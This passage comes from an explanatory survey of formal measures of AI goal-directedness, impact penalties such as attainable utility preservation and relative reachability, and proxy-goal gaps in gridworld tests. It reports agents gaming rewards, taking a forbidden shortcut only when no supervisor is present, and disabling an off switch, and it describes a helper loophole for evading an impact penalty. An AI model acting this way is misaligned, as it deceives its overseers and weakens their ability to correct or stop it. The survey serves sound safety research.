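Suppose the rules and aim of chess take 2,000 bits to describe, and suitable beliefs about opponents take another 500. If no program shorter than 50,000 bits plays as well as a certain chess program, that program has a $g$ of at least 47,500, because a short description of its goal and beliefs explains much of its behaviour. The contrived goal "make exactly the moves this program makes" has to contain the program, so it is about as long as the policy it explains and gives a $g$ of about zero. Contrived beliefs, such as a conviction that any other move leads to disaster, fail because they also have to contain the program.

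By Kosoy's measure, a machine that blindly presses the button for Make has almost no goal-directed intelligence, because "press the left button" is shorter than any description of diamonds. MEG gives the same machine the highest possible score. The results differ because MEG compares the agent with a random one, while Kosoy's measure depends on whether the policy would be hard to arrive at without the goal.

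A problem with the definition is that "the best policy for $U$, given beliefs $\zeta$" is itself a short description of a policy, so it seems that no policy could be much more complex than its goal and beliefs together. Kosoy first addressed this by having $C$ combine the length of the program with the time and memory needed to prepare it and for it to act. The best chess policy, for example, is easy to describe but takes a lot of computation to run. Kosoy later noticed that length alone also works if the agent's beliefs are close to the simplicity prior. No program can compute that prior exactly, so the short description needn't correspond to any program. A policy has infinite $g$ if no computable policy does as well.

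For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, $g$ is essentially optimisation power applied to policies, with each policy weighted by $2^{-C}$. In the chess example, the policies that play well enough have a total weight of roughly $2^{-50{,}000}$, which gives 50,000 bits of optimisation. To get $g$, we subtract the penalties for the goal and the beliefs from that figure. Switching reference machines changes $g$ by at most a constant, but it can reverse the Legg–Hutter ranking. The constant can be large, though, and nobody can calculate $g$ exactly for a real agent.

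Much of the theory is conjecture. Kosoy expects that a randomly chosen policy is very unlikely to have high goal-directed intelligence. Another conjecture is that highly intelligent agents have a nearly unique goal, in the sense that if two pairs of goal and beliefs both justify a high $g$, the best policy for one pair also does well by the other. Kosoy has since said that the formal version is probably false as written, though some variant might hold. A critic pointed out that even a true version wouldn't identify the goal, since different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that any of those functions would do, because the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal.

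*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for inferring a person's goals, adds a simplicity prior over utility functions to Kosoy and Appel's comparison with random policies. Suppose each bit of intelligence doubles a goal's weight and each bit of complexity halves it. A 10-bit goal on which the person beats all but one in $2^{15}$ policies then has a weight of $2^{15-10}=2^5$. A contrived 40-bit goal on which the person beats all but one in $2^{30}$ has a weight of $2^{-10}$, about 33,000 times smaller. The method can therefore treat odd behaviour as imperfect pursuit of a simple goal instead of perfect pursuit of an odd one. But the paper acknowledges that a search for intelligent agents with simple goals might find chess programs and thermometers before it finds a person.

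*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* defines several measures for each goal. One is how often the agent reaches the goal, minus a correction for how easily a random policy would reach it. Another is the value the agent loses by taking a poor action, divided by the value of the best action. This ratio depends on where zero is set, as does regret divided by the best policy's expected utility. A commenter who pointed this out saw it as a symptom of a wider problem, that the formulas were ad hoc stand-ins for an intuition.

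### Agents and devices

A robot that presses the same button ten times is not doing so by luck, but it may be following a fixed rule rather than pursuing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares these two explanations directly. A *device* reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and an *agent* acts to maximise a utility function. Dennett's examples show the difference. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because they also predict the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room at 19 degrees" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays go, only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to write out its rules.

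Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and $M_g$ the same for many possible agents. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. An agent instead heads for one of the balloons and makes a mistake with some fixed probability. The table shows the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better prediction.

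| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

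The long detour is stronger evidence of an agent than the straight path, with odds of roughly 98,000 to 1 compared with 940 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and the longer path contained more decisions that fitted the goal. The triangle that switched goals is judged to be an agent only if the agent explanation allows such switches. Without them, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation is preferred.

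The result depends as much on the lists of devices and agents as on the behaviour. Suppose the diamond robot chooses Make ten times in a row, and we apply the paper's formulas with $U$ and $R$ as the two possible goals. If a device picks each of the three actions with some unknown fixed probability, the robot has a 75% chance of being an agent. If we give half the devices' weight to machines that only press one button, the chance drops to 21%. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer, and regard this as true to Dennett.

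They also face Kosoy's difficulty in reverse. If every program counts as a possible device, one of them is a general planner that takes a goal as input, so describing something as a device is never much more complex than describing it as an agent. They suggest a prior that penalises slow programs. But if the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, nearly everything then looks like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty for complex goals to compensate.

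### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that value reward for its own sake above all else. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

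The argument depends on what reward does during training. A later note limits the essay to *policy-gradient* methods that don't learn a model of the environment. These methods run a neural network, record the reward, and adjust the network so that actions with above-average reward become more likely. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it. In Turner's view, reward instills habits of thought in the network, and what the network ends up pursuing depends on which habits it acquired.

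The diamond robot shows how an agent can learn to pursue something other than the action with the highest reward. Suppose it begins training with a probability of 0.5 for Make, 0.499 for Wait and 0.001 for Photo, so its average reward is 0.42. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected push towards an action is its probability times its advantage over the average. That gives $0.5\times0.32=0.16$ for Make and $0.001\times0.58\approx0.0006$ for Photo. Photo earns the most reward, but training at first pushes about 275 times harder towards Make. If training ends early enough, the robot will make diamonds even with a picture in reach. With enough exploration, the same method would eventually settle on Photo, so we can't conclude from this example that trained agents are safe from wireheading. An agent's total reward in training isn't enough to determine what it pursues afterwards, so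 that has to be tested empirically.

*two notions of a goal* separates learning from acting in a similar way. Once an agent's training has ended, it only chooses actions, and reward no longer changes it. People and other agents that keep learning do both at once, so they can still form a habit of collecting reward later.

Measures of goal-directedness could help here if someone tests the agent in situations where the reward and the task call for different actions. For example, the owner could switch off the camera for Make and leave it on for Photo. A robot that still runs the press would be choosing the task even though it earns no reward.

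### Tests on language models

Low scores can also come from lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with a variant of the normalised score. The baseline is a random policy, and the upper end is the best the model could do with its capabilities. A less skilled model that makes full use of its capabilities therefore scores 1, which is higher than the score of a more skilled model that uses only some of its capabilities.

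One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is 5 to 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block cuts the typical error from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres, so repeated measurement helps. To find out what a model is capable of, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated which two blocks it would stack if it estimated heights equally well during the tower task. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16, the model would score 0.5.

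They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its capabilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. They left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results are a poor guide to later systems.

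Everitt and colleagues assess only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully during the task. A model could therefore score low because it made only a half-hearted effort to build the tower, or because it was fully committed to being brief.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such competing pulls in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by having OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on quirks of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still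 picked it up in 17% of runs. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs, while an indifferent agent would do so about half the time. Its success rate was 71% with the key and 76% without, but with about a hundred runs, that difference could be due to chance.

The models' tendency to go for the key fits Turner's view that training instills habits, since fetching keys is usually useful in games and stories. The models may also have simply misread the instructions. Neither experiment tests whether these models pursue reward, because neither offers the choice in Turner's definition, which is between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward.

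Arghal and colleagues add that a system with other goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. Behaviour can also mislead when the agent is mistaken about its surroundings. A robot that can't tell diamonds from pictures may choose Photo while trying to make a diamond. MEG would give it −0.41 towards $U$, with the sign correction, because MEG uses the evaluator's model of the room. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained small decoders to read the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The decoded maps were coarse but roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. With such a map, an evaluator can check whether a wrong turn in the real maze was a sensible move in the maze as the model represented it.

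## Measuring an agent's impact relative to a goal

Whatever an agent is pursuing, its owner may want to know how much difference it makes. Researchers use the word *impact* for two quantities. One is the difference the agent makes to the goal,

$$\mathbf E[U\mid\pi]-\mathbf E[U\mid\text{baseline}],$$

where the baseline is the policy or course of events with which we compare the agent. (The normalised score divides this by the largest difference any policy could make.) The other is the change the agent causes in *attainable utility*, the highest expected utility still within reach from a given situation.

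An example with two moves shows how they differ. The diamond robot has only enough carbon to run the press once, and the camera reports after the second move. The robot can still make a diamond, show the photograph or wait, but it can now also burn the carbon or smash the camera, which then always reports "no diamond". In the second column, the robot waits after its first move and is compared with a robot that waits twice. In the last two columns, the robot makes the best possible second move.

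| First move | Difference made to U | Attainable U | Attainable R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Make | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Smash the camera | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Burn the carbon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The action Make has a large impact by the first definition but none by the second, because a robot that waits can still run the press a move later. Burning the carbon has no impact by the first definition, because it leaves the owner with exactly as many diamonds as two rounds of waiting would. It has a large impact by the second, because the robot can no longer make a diamond.

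The last column shows what goes wrong if we calculate attainable utility from the camera's report. Smashing the camera cuts attainable $R$ from 1 to 0, which counts as a large loss even though the robot can still make a diamond. Burning the carbon leaves attainable $R$ at 1, because the photograph still works. An owner who wants diamonds needs a measure based on $U$, which depends on what is actually in the room.

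The first quantity can also miss harm, because it is an average. Suppose another machine would have used the carbon if the robot hadn't, and it also succeeds 80% of the time. Make then has an average impact of zero. But if the two machines fail independently, then in 16% of all cases the robot fails when the other machine would have succeeded. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty for how often an action does harm compared with a reference action. The designer either fixes the reference action in advance or takes it from a baseline policy.

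### The choice of baseline

Suppose a diamond is lying on a conveyor belt that leads to a crusher, and a robot lifts it off. The impact of the rescue depends on what we compare it with:

| Baseline | Chance that the diamond survives | Impact of the rescue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state: the world stays as it was | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction: the robot does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Default policy: the old machine, which catches nine stones in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 |

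An owner deciding whether to replace the old machine needs the last figure. The first figure shows only that nothing has got worse since the robot arrived.

Inaction is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the AI is off or that it is on but idle. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an AI that changes the features of the world as little as possible compared with a world in which it was never switched on. If the robot had stayed off, the owner might have lifted the diamond off the belt himself, so the rescue would have no impact by this measure. But if he sees an idle robot standing by the belt, he may leave the job to it, and compared with that world the rescue would have an impact.

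The baseline matters even more when designers subtract impact from an agent's reward to discourage side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a poor baseline itself causes bad behaviour. In a restaurant where a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, eating the sushi is an irreversible change. An agent that is penalized for every departure from the starting state therefore has a reason to take the sushi away so the customer can't eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

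Comparing the outcome with a baseline in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but can lead to *offsetting*, where the agent undoes what it achieved. If the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off a belt, it can lift the vase off, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It does this because the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for every step in which the vase is intact.

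Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as a new impact. Comparing only the next states would miss delayed effects, since a vase just put on a belt is still whole. Both groups therefore compare what would happen if the agent stayed idle for a while after each choice.

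Doing nothing isn't always harmless, however. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent does nothing, it crashes and the coffee spills anyway, so it gets no penalty for spilling the coffee. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a sensible default is hard to define for every task.

### Attainable utility preservation

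Turner and his co-authors built their penalty on the second kind of impact. They assume that designers will often misstate a goal and correct it later, which doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked the equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal. Since nobody has written that goal down, they try to keep the agent able to pursue a range of other goals. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making anything the machine could produce, probably including what the designers wanted.

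The method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of *auxiliary goals*. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the attainable utility for goal $i$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. If $r$ is the reward for the task, the agent maximises

$$r_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

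With $U$ and $R$ as the auxiliary goals, the denominator for the diamond robot is $0.8+1=1.8$. Smashing the camera has a scaled penalty of $1/1.8\approx0.56$, and burning the carbon has a scaled penalty of $0.8/1.8\approx0.44$. Suppose the robot's task is to warm the room, and burning the carbon earns a reward of 0.2. With $\lambda=0.67$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the reward for burning minus its weighted penalty is $0.2-0.67\times0.44\approx-0.10$, so the robot does nothing. If $R$ is the only auxiliary goal, burning the carbon has no penalty, so the robot burns it.

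The division cancels the units only if all the goals change scale together. If a diamond is worth 10 instead of 1, the scaled penalty for burning doubles to 0.89 and the penalty for smashing falls to 0.11.

The penalty applies to gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because the designers must be able to switch the robot off and correct it. A robot that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the off switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages desirable changes. Later work has taken both approaches. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but counts only losses.

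### Counting states instead of goals

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, *relative reachability*, counts how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach. An earlier approach had asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. That gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability compares the current state $s_t$ with the baseline state $s'_t$ across the set $\mathcal S$ of all states:

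$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t;s)-\mathrm{reach}(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{reach}(x;s)$ is the highest probability of getting from $x$ to $s$, or a discounted version that also falls with the number of steps.

In the diamond room, suppose the camera is either working or smashed, and the carbon is raw, ruined or a diamond, which makes six states. Burning the carbon ruins it, and so does a failed press. With no limit on moves, the robot can reach the two diamond states from the start with probability 0.8 and the other four with certainty. Smashing the camera makes the three states with a working camera unreachable, so $d=(1+1+0.8)/6\approx0.47$. Burning the carbon makes the raw and diamond states unreachable, whether the camera is working or smashed, so $d=2(1+0.8)/6=0.6$.

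This measure detects both acts and ranks burning as worse, but the ranking depends partly on how many states the camera can be in. If a working camera can point in three directions, there are twelve states. Smashing the camera then scores $3(2.8)/12=0.7$, more than the 0.6 that burning still scores, although the camera's direction has nothing to do with diamonds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care much more about reaching some states than others. The weights would then contain much of the same information as a utility function.

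Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only for losses. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) places both in a family of measures that compare values between the current state and a baseline. This family includes the *future tasks* approach, which measures whether the agent could still complete later tasks that it could have completed from the baseline.

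### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time for at most 20 steps. The agent usually earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the researchers subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it caused a particular side effect. They drew 30 random auxiliary goals, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

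| Agent | Crate not stuck in corner | Person not hit | Off switch left alone | Rescued vase not put back | Pallet not blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
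| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The agent without a penalty passed the last two tests, so the failures there came from the penalties. The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains too.

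A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps in which it could disable the switch. If it did nothing on the first, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately hardly changed the learned attainable utilities. The planning agents avoided this problem by simulating several idle steps in a row.

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and measure with 20 random seeds, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the unsafe behaviour 0. In the sushi restaurant, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the vase world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while one with a discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0 when the baseline was inaction from the start. All the penalties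 did well in both environments when the baseline was stepwise inaction.

For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one with the best hidden score. The zeros are strong evidence because none of the eight strengths did better. The high scores are weaker evidence, since a designer who had such a hidden score in practice could train on it.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built on the Game of Life. An agent walks through a large grid of living cells and earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, but it can easily destroy fragile green patterns as it goes. The game has billions of states, too many to list or to check which can be reached from which.

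The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which was not chosen by hand. The agent first moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress each of 100,000 pictures of the screen into one number. The auxiliary goal was to raise that number. The agent spent a million steps learning to do this, then 3.9 million more learning the task with the penalty. These periods were longer for some tasks.

The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final green cells with the pattern that would have formed if the game had run without the agent. They measured how far the cells would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. For most tasks, they used four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds for each set.

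| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents with a cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks than agents with the attainable utility penalty, but they also earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned nothing and wandered about. The world changes much on its own only in that task, so this result fits what the gridworlds showed about using the starting state as a baseline.

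These results are encouraging, but the agents played the same levels they had trained on, and some findings remain unexplained. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

### Goals about observations

Turner's first version of the theory, from 2018, used utility functions over the agent's actions and observations. It included every such function that a program can compute and gave simpler ones more weight. One reason for using actions and observations was that the designer doesn't have to specify what the world consists of. Relative reachability needs a list of states and a way to tell them apart, which again raises the problem of finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model.

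The other reason was that what the goals were about might hardly matter. Resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal, so Turner expected even goals about observations to become easier or harder as the agent gained or lost power. On this view, burning useful material would make many of those goals harder to achieve.

The two-move robot is a counterexample for goals that depend only on the final report. After burning the carbon, the robot can still produce whichever report such a goal favours, by showing the photograph or smashing the camera, so its ability to achieve these goals does not change. Turner's version also allowed goals that mention actions, and burning the carbon does affect some of those. The chance of achieving "press the button for Make and then see a report of a diamond" falls from 0.74 to 0.1. But that goal's weight depends on the length of its program, regardless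 of how much anyone wants a diamond.

Turner recognised part of this danger, describing a device that infers which goal the agent is maximising and displays observations that keep the agent's attainable utility unchanged while the agent acts freely in the world.

The 2019 experiments don't test this, because their random goals covered the whole state of the grid. A goal that gives every state its own random number depends on where the crate is, even if nobody had crates in mind. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal came from pictures of the screen and still helped, but the agent couldn't change how the game drew the screen, so it had nothing like the photograph. The researchers also scored side effects on the green cells themselves.

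An agent can change the world a great deal without affecting how well a goal defined over it can be achieved. For example, a robot that rearranges every stone in a warehouse may leave the owner just as able to sell them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* counts changes in features and would register the rearrangement, while a measure of attainable utility would register only its effect on how well the goals can be achieved.

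### Loopholes and missing goals

A critic of the 2018 version described an agent that builds a helper. The helper works as hard as it can on the agent's main goal, but if the agent asks, it will switch to an auxiliary goal and pursue it exactly as well as the agent could have alone. Attainable utility for every auxiliary goal therefore stays the same, and the agent receives no penalty whatever the helper does.

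Turner had argued that creating a powerful successor has as much impact as being one. This holds if the agent can use all of the helper's power for any goal, but this helper deliberately holds back. He had also proposed penalising any action that doesn't bring the main goal closer than doing nothing would. This rule would penalise a device whose only purpose is to lower the penalty, but the helper does serve the main goal. A better reply is to make the agent's own goal one of the auxiliary goals, an option Turner raised early and later emphasised. A helper that is achieving that goal would then raise the agent's attainable utility for it and incur a penalty.

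Loopholes like this matter most when an agent is maximising the penalised reward, because it then has a reason to look for them. An evaluator who only wants to know how a robot has affected the supply of diamonds can compute attainable $U$ afterwards, and the robot gains nothing by exploiting loopholes in a measure it wasn't trained on.

The evaluator still has to worry about goals that nobody included. Turner and colleagues reply that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. In the crate gridworld, five random goals were enough, although none of them was specifically about avoiding side effects. This is good evidence that a few goals are enough when they depend on the whole state, but much weaker evidence when they all refer to the same part of the world, as in the smashed camera example.

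The calculation also uses the agent's abilities instead of its owner's. If the diamond robot locks everyone else out of the room, it can still attain a $U$ of 0.8, but its owner can now attain only 0. *Be Considerate* (2021) has an agent consider how its actions affect what another agent, such as the owner, can achieve. The designer must then know something about what the other agent wants and can do.

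Attainable utility also depends on someone's beliefs, because it is an expectation. In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a reader asks whether we should preserve the expected value of a goal or the value itself. Suppose the diamond robot inspects its press and learns that the press works only 30% of the time. If we calculate attainable $U$ from the robot's beliefs, attainable $U$ drops from 0.8 to 0.3, as if the inspection had damaged the press. An evaluator who already knew the true figure would see no impact.

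### Setting the strength of the penalty

The theory does not determine $\lambda$, even with good goals and a good baseline. In the gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. Finishing ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unreachable, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the agent's total was $1-\lambda$, which is negative.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength while the agent works. They replace the attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each step they update

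$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=1$, a harmful step raises $\lambda$ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so it holds steady at one harmful step in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate stays within the target even if the situations are chosen by an adversary, and their tests on coding tasks and text-based games came close to the chosen rates. The proof requires the cautious default to be safe, which it isn't for the driver on the winding road. It also controls only the harm that someone observes, so burning the carbon counts only if the overseer who sets $\ell_t$ checks the carbon and not just the camera.

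*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks low impact above task reward instead of trading one against the other at a fixed rate. Its agent has five separate utility functions in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having low impact and, last, doing its task. No amount of task reward can make up for a larger impact, so a robot that could make a diamond only by slightly reducing its other options would not make the diamond. The low-impact function extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state and relies on its beliefs. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety requirements, even when it has learned each function with some error.

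## Measuring how far a proxy departs from the goal

Turner and colleagues could tell when an impact penalty had failed because they also scored each agent on a measure hidden from it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a set of test worlds built around this idea. The agent observes a reward function, which serves as the proxy, while the evaluator scores the agent with a separate performance function that represents the designers' goal. Both functions are defined exactly, so an evaluator can measure how far the proxy departs from the goal.

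### Hidden performance functions

The worlds are gridworlds of at most 10 by 10 squares. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step normally costs 1 point. In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In these four worlds, both algorithms learned to earn high rewards but did badly on the hidden score:

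| World | What the reward counts | What the hidden score counts | What the agents learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, minus 30 for a forbidden shortcut if a supervisor is present | The same, but the shortcut always costs 30 | To take the shortcut when unsupervised |
| Boat race | Entering arrow squares clockwise | Net clockwise progress around the track | To step back and forth on one arrow |
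| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | To put a bucket over their heads, which makes every tomato look watered |
| Side effects | Reaching the goal quickly | The same, minus 5 or 10 if a box ends up stuck | To ignore whether the box gets stuck |

In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points for stepping onto an arrow square. An agent that steps on and off the same arrow nets 1 point every two steps, or 50 in an episode. Sailing laps earns the same amount, so the reward does not favor laps.

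The agents never observe the hidden score, which can make the test seem unfair. Leike and colleagues chose this design because they expect designers of real applications to leave things out of the reward without noticing.

Agents that behave differently can have the same average gap between the scores. In the absent supervisor world, the supervisor is away half the time, and the scores differ by 30 only when the agent takes the shortcut unsupervised. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised therefore has an average gap of 15. So does an agent that always takes it, because the punishment for being caught lowers both scores equally. To tell the two agents apart, the evaluator has to look at the supervised episodes separately.

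*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the same worlds. In the absent supervisor world, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39, a gap of 14.7. The gaps for the other three models ranged from 13.5 to 17.1. Unlike the agents from 2017, these models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

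These gaps are weak evidence that the models were exploiting the reward, because the prompts didn't explain the objective or the rewards. In the boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. But a related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48.42 without that instruction, so the missing instructions don't fully explain the gaps.

GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares in the boat race, yet its hidden score of 12.66 was higher than its reward of 9.43. The hidden score counts progress around the track and the reward counts points, so the difference between them means little.

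An agent can also get a good hidden score by luck. In a world with an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden function, which rewards agents for not avoiding interruption. The model had mistaken the square that shuts it down for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the rewards. Training raised the reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. They attribute this to the models' existing skill, which let the models settle on a high-reward strategy before finding a safer one.

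Researchers choose the hidden function, and their choice affects the measured gap. In one world, a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 extra points but makes 90% of its later moves random. Leike and colleagues use the same function for reward and performance there, so an agent that drinks the whisky has no gap. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts the 5 points from the hidden score, so the same agent has a gap of 5.

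### When a proxy is hackable

A test in one world shows what a particular agent did with a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked instead whether any agent could do harm by improving its score on the proxy. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected value of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_U(\pi)$ its expected value under the goal. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

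$$J_R(\pi)<J_R(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_U(\pi)>J_U(\pi').$$

For the diamond robot, switching from Make to Photo raises the expected reward from 0.74 to 1 and lowers the expected utility from 0.8 to 0, so the camera's report is a hackable proxy. If Photo isn't available, reward and utility always rise and fall together, so the proxy is unhackable.

A proxy can omit parts of the goal and still be unhackable if the agent has few options. In an example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy and lower the goal. But if the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the goal from 2 to 1.

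The proxy that counts two rooms is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the goal. If it then stops cleaning the kitchen but cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the goal falls to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If we consider all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. The argument is short for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it:

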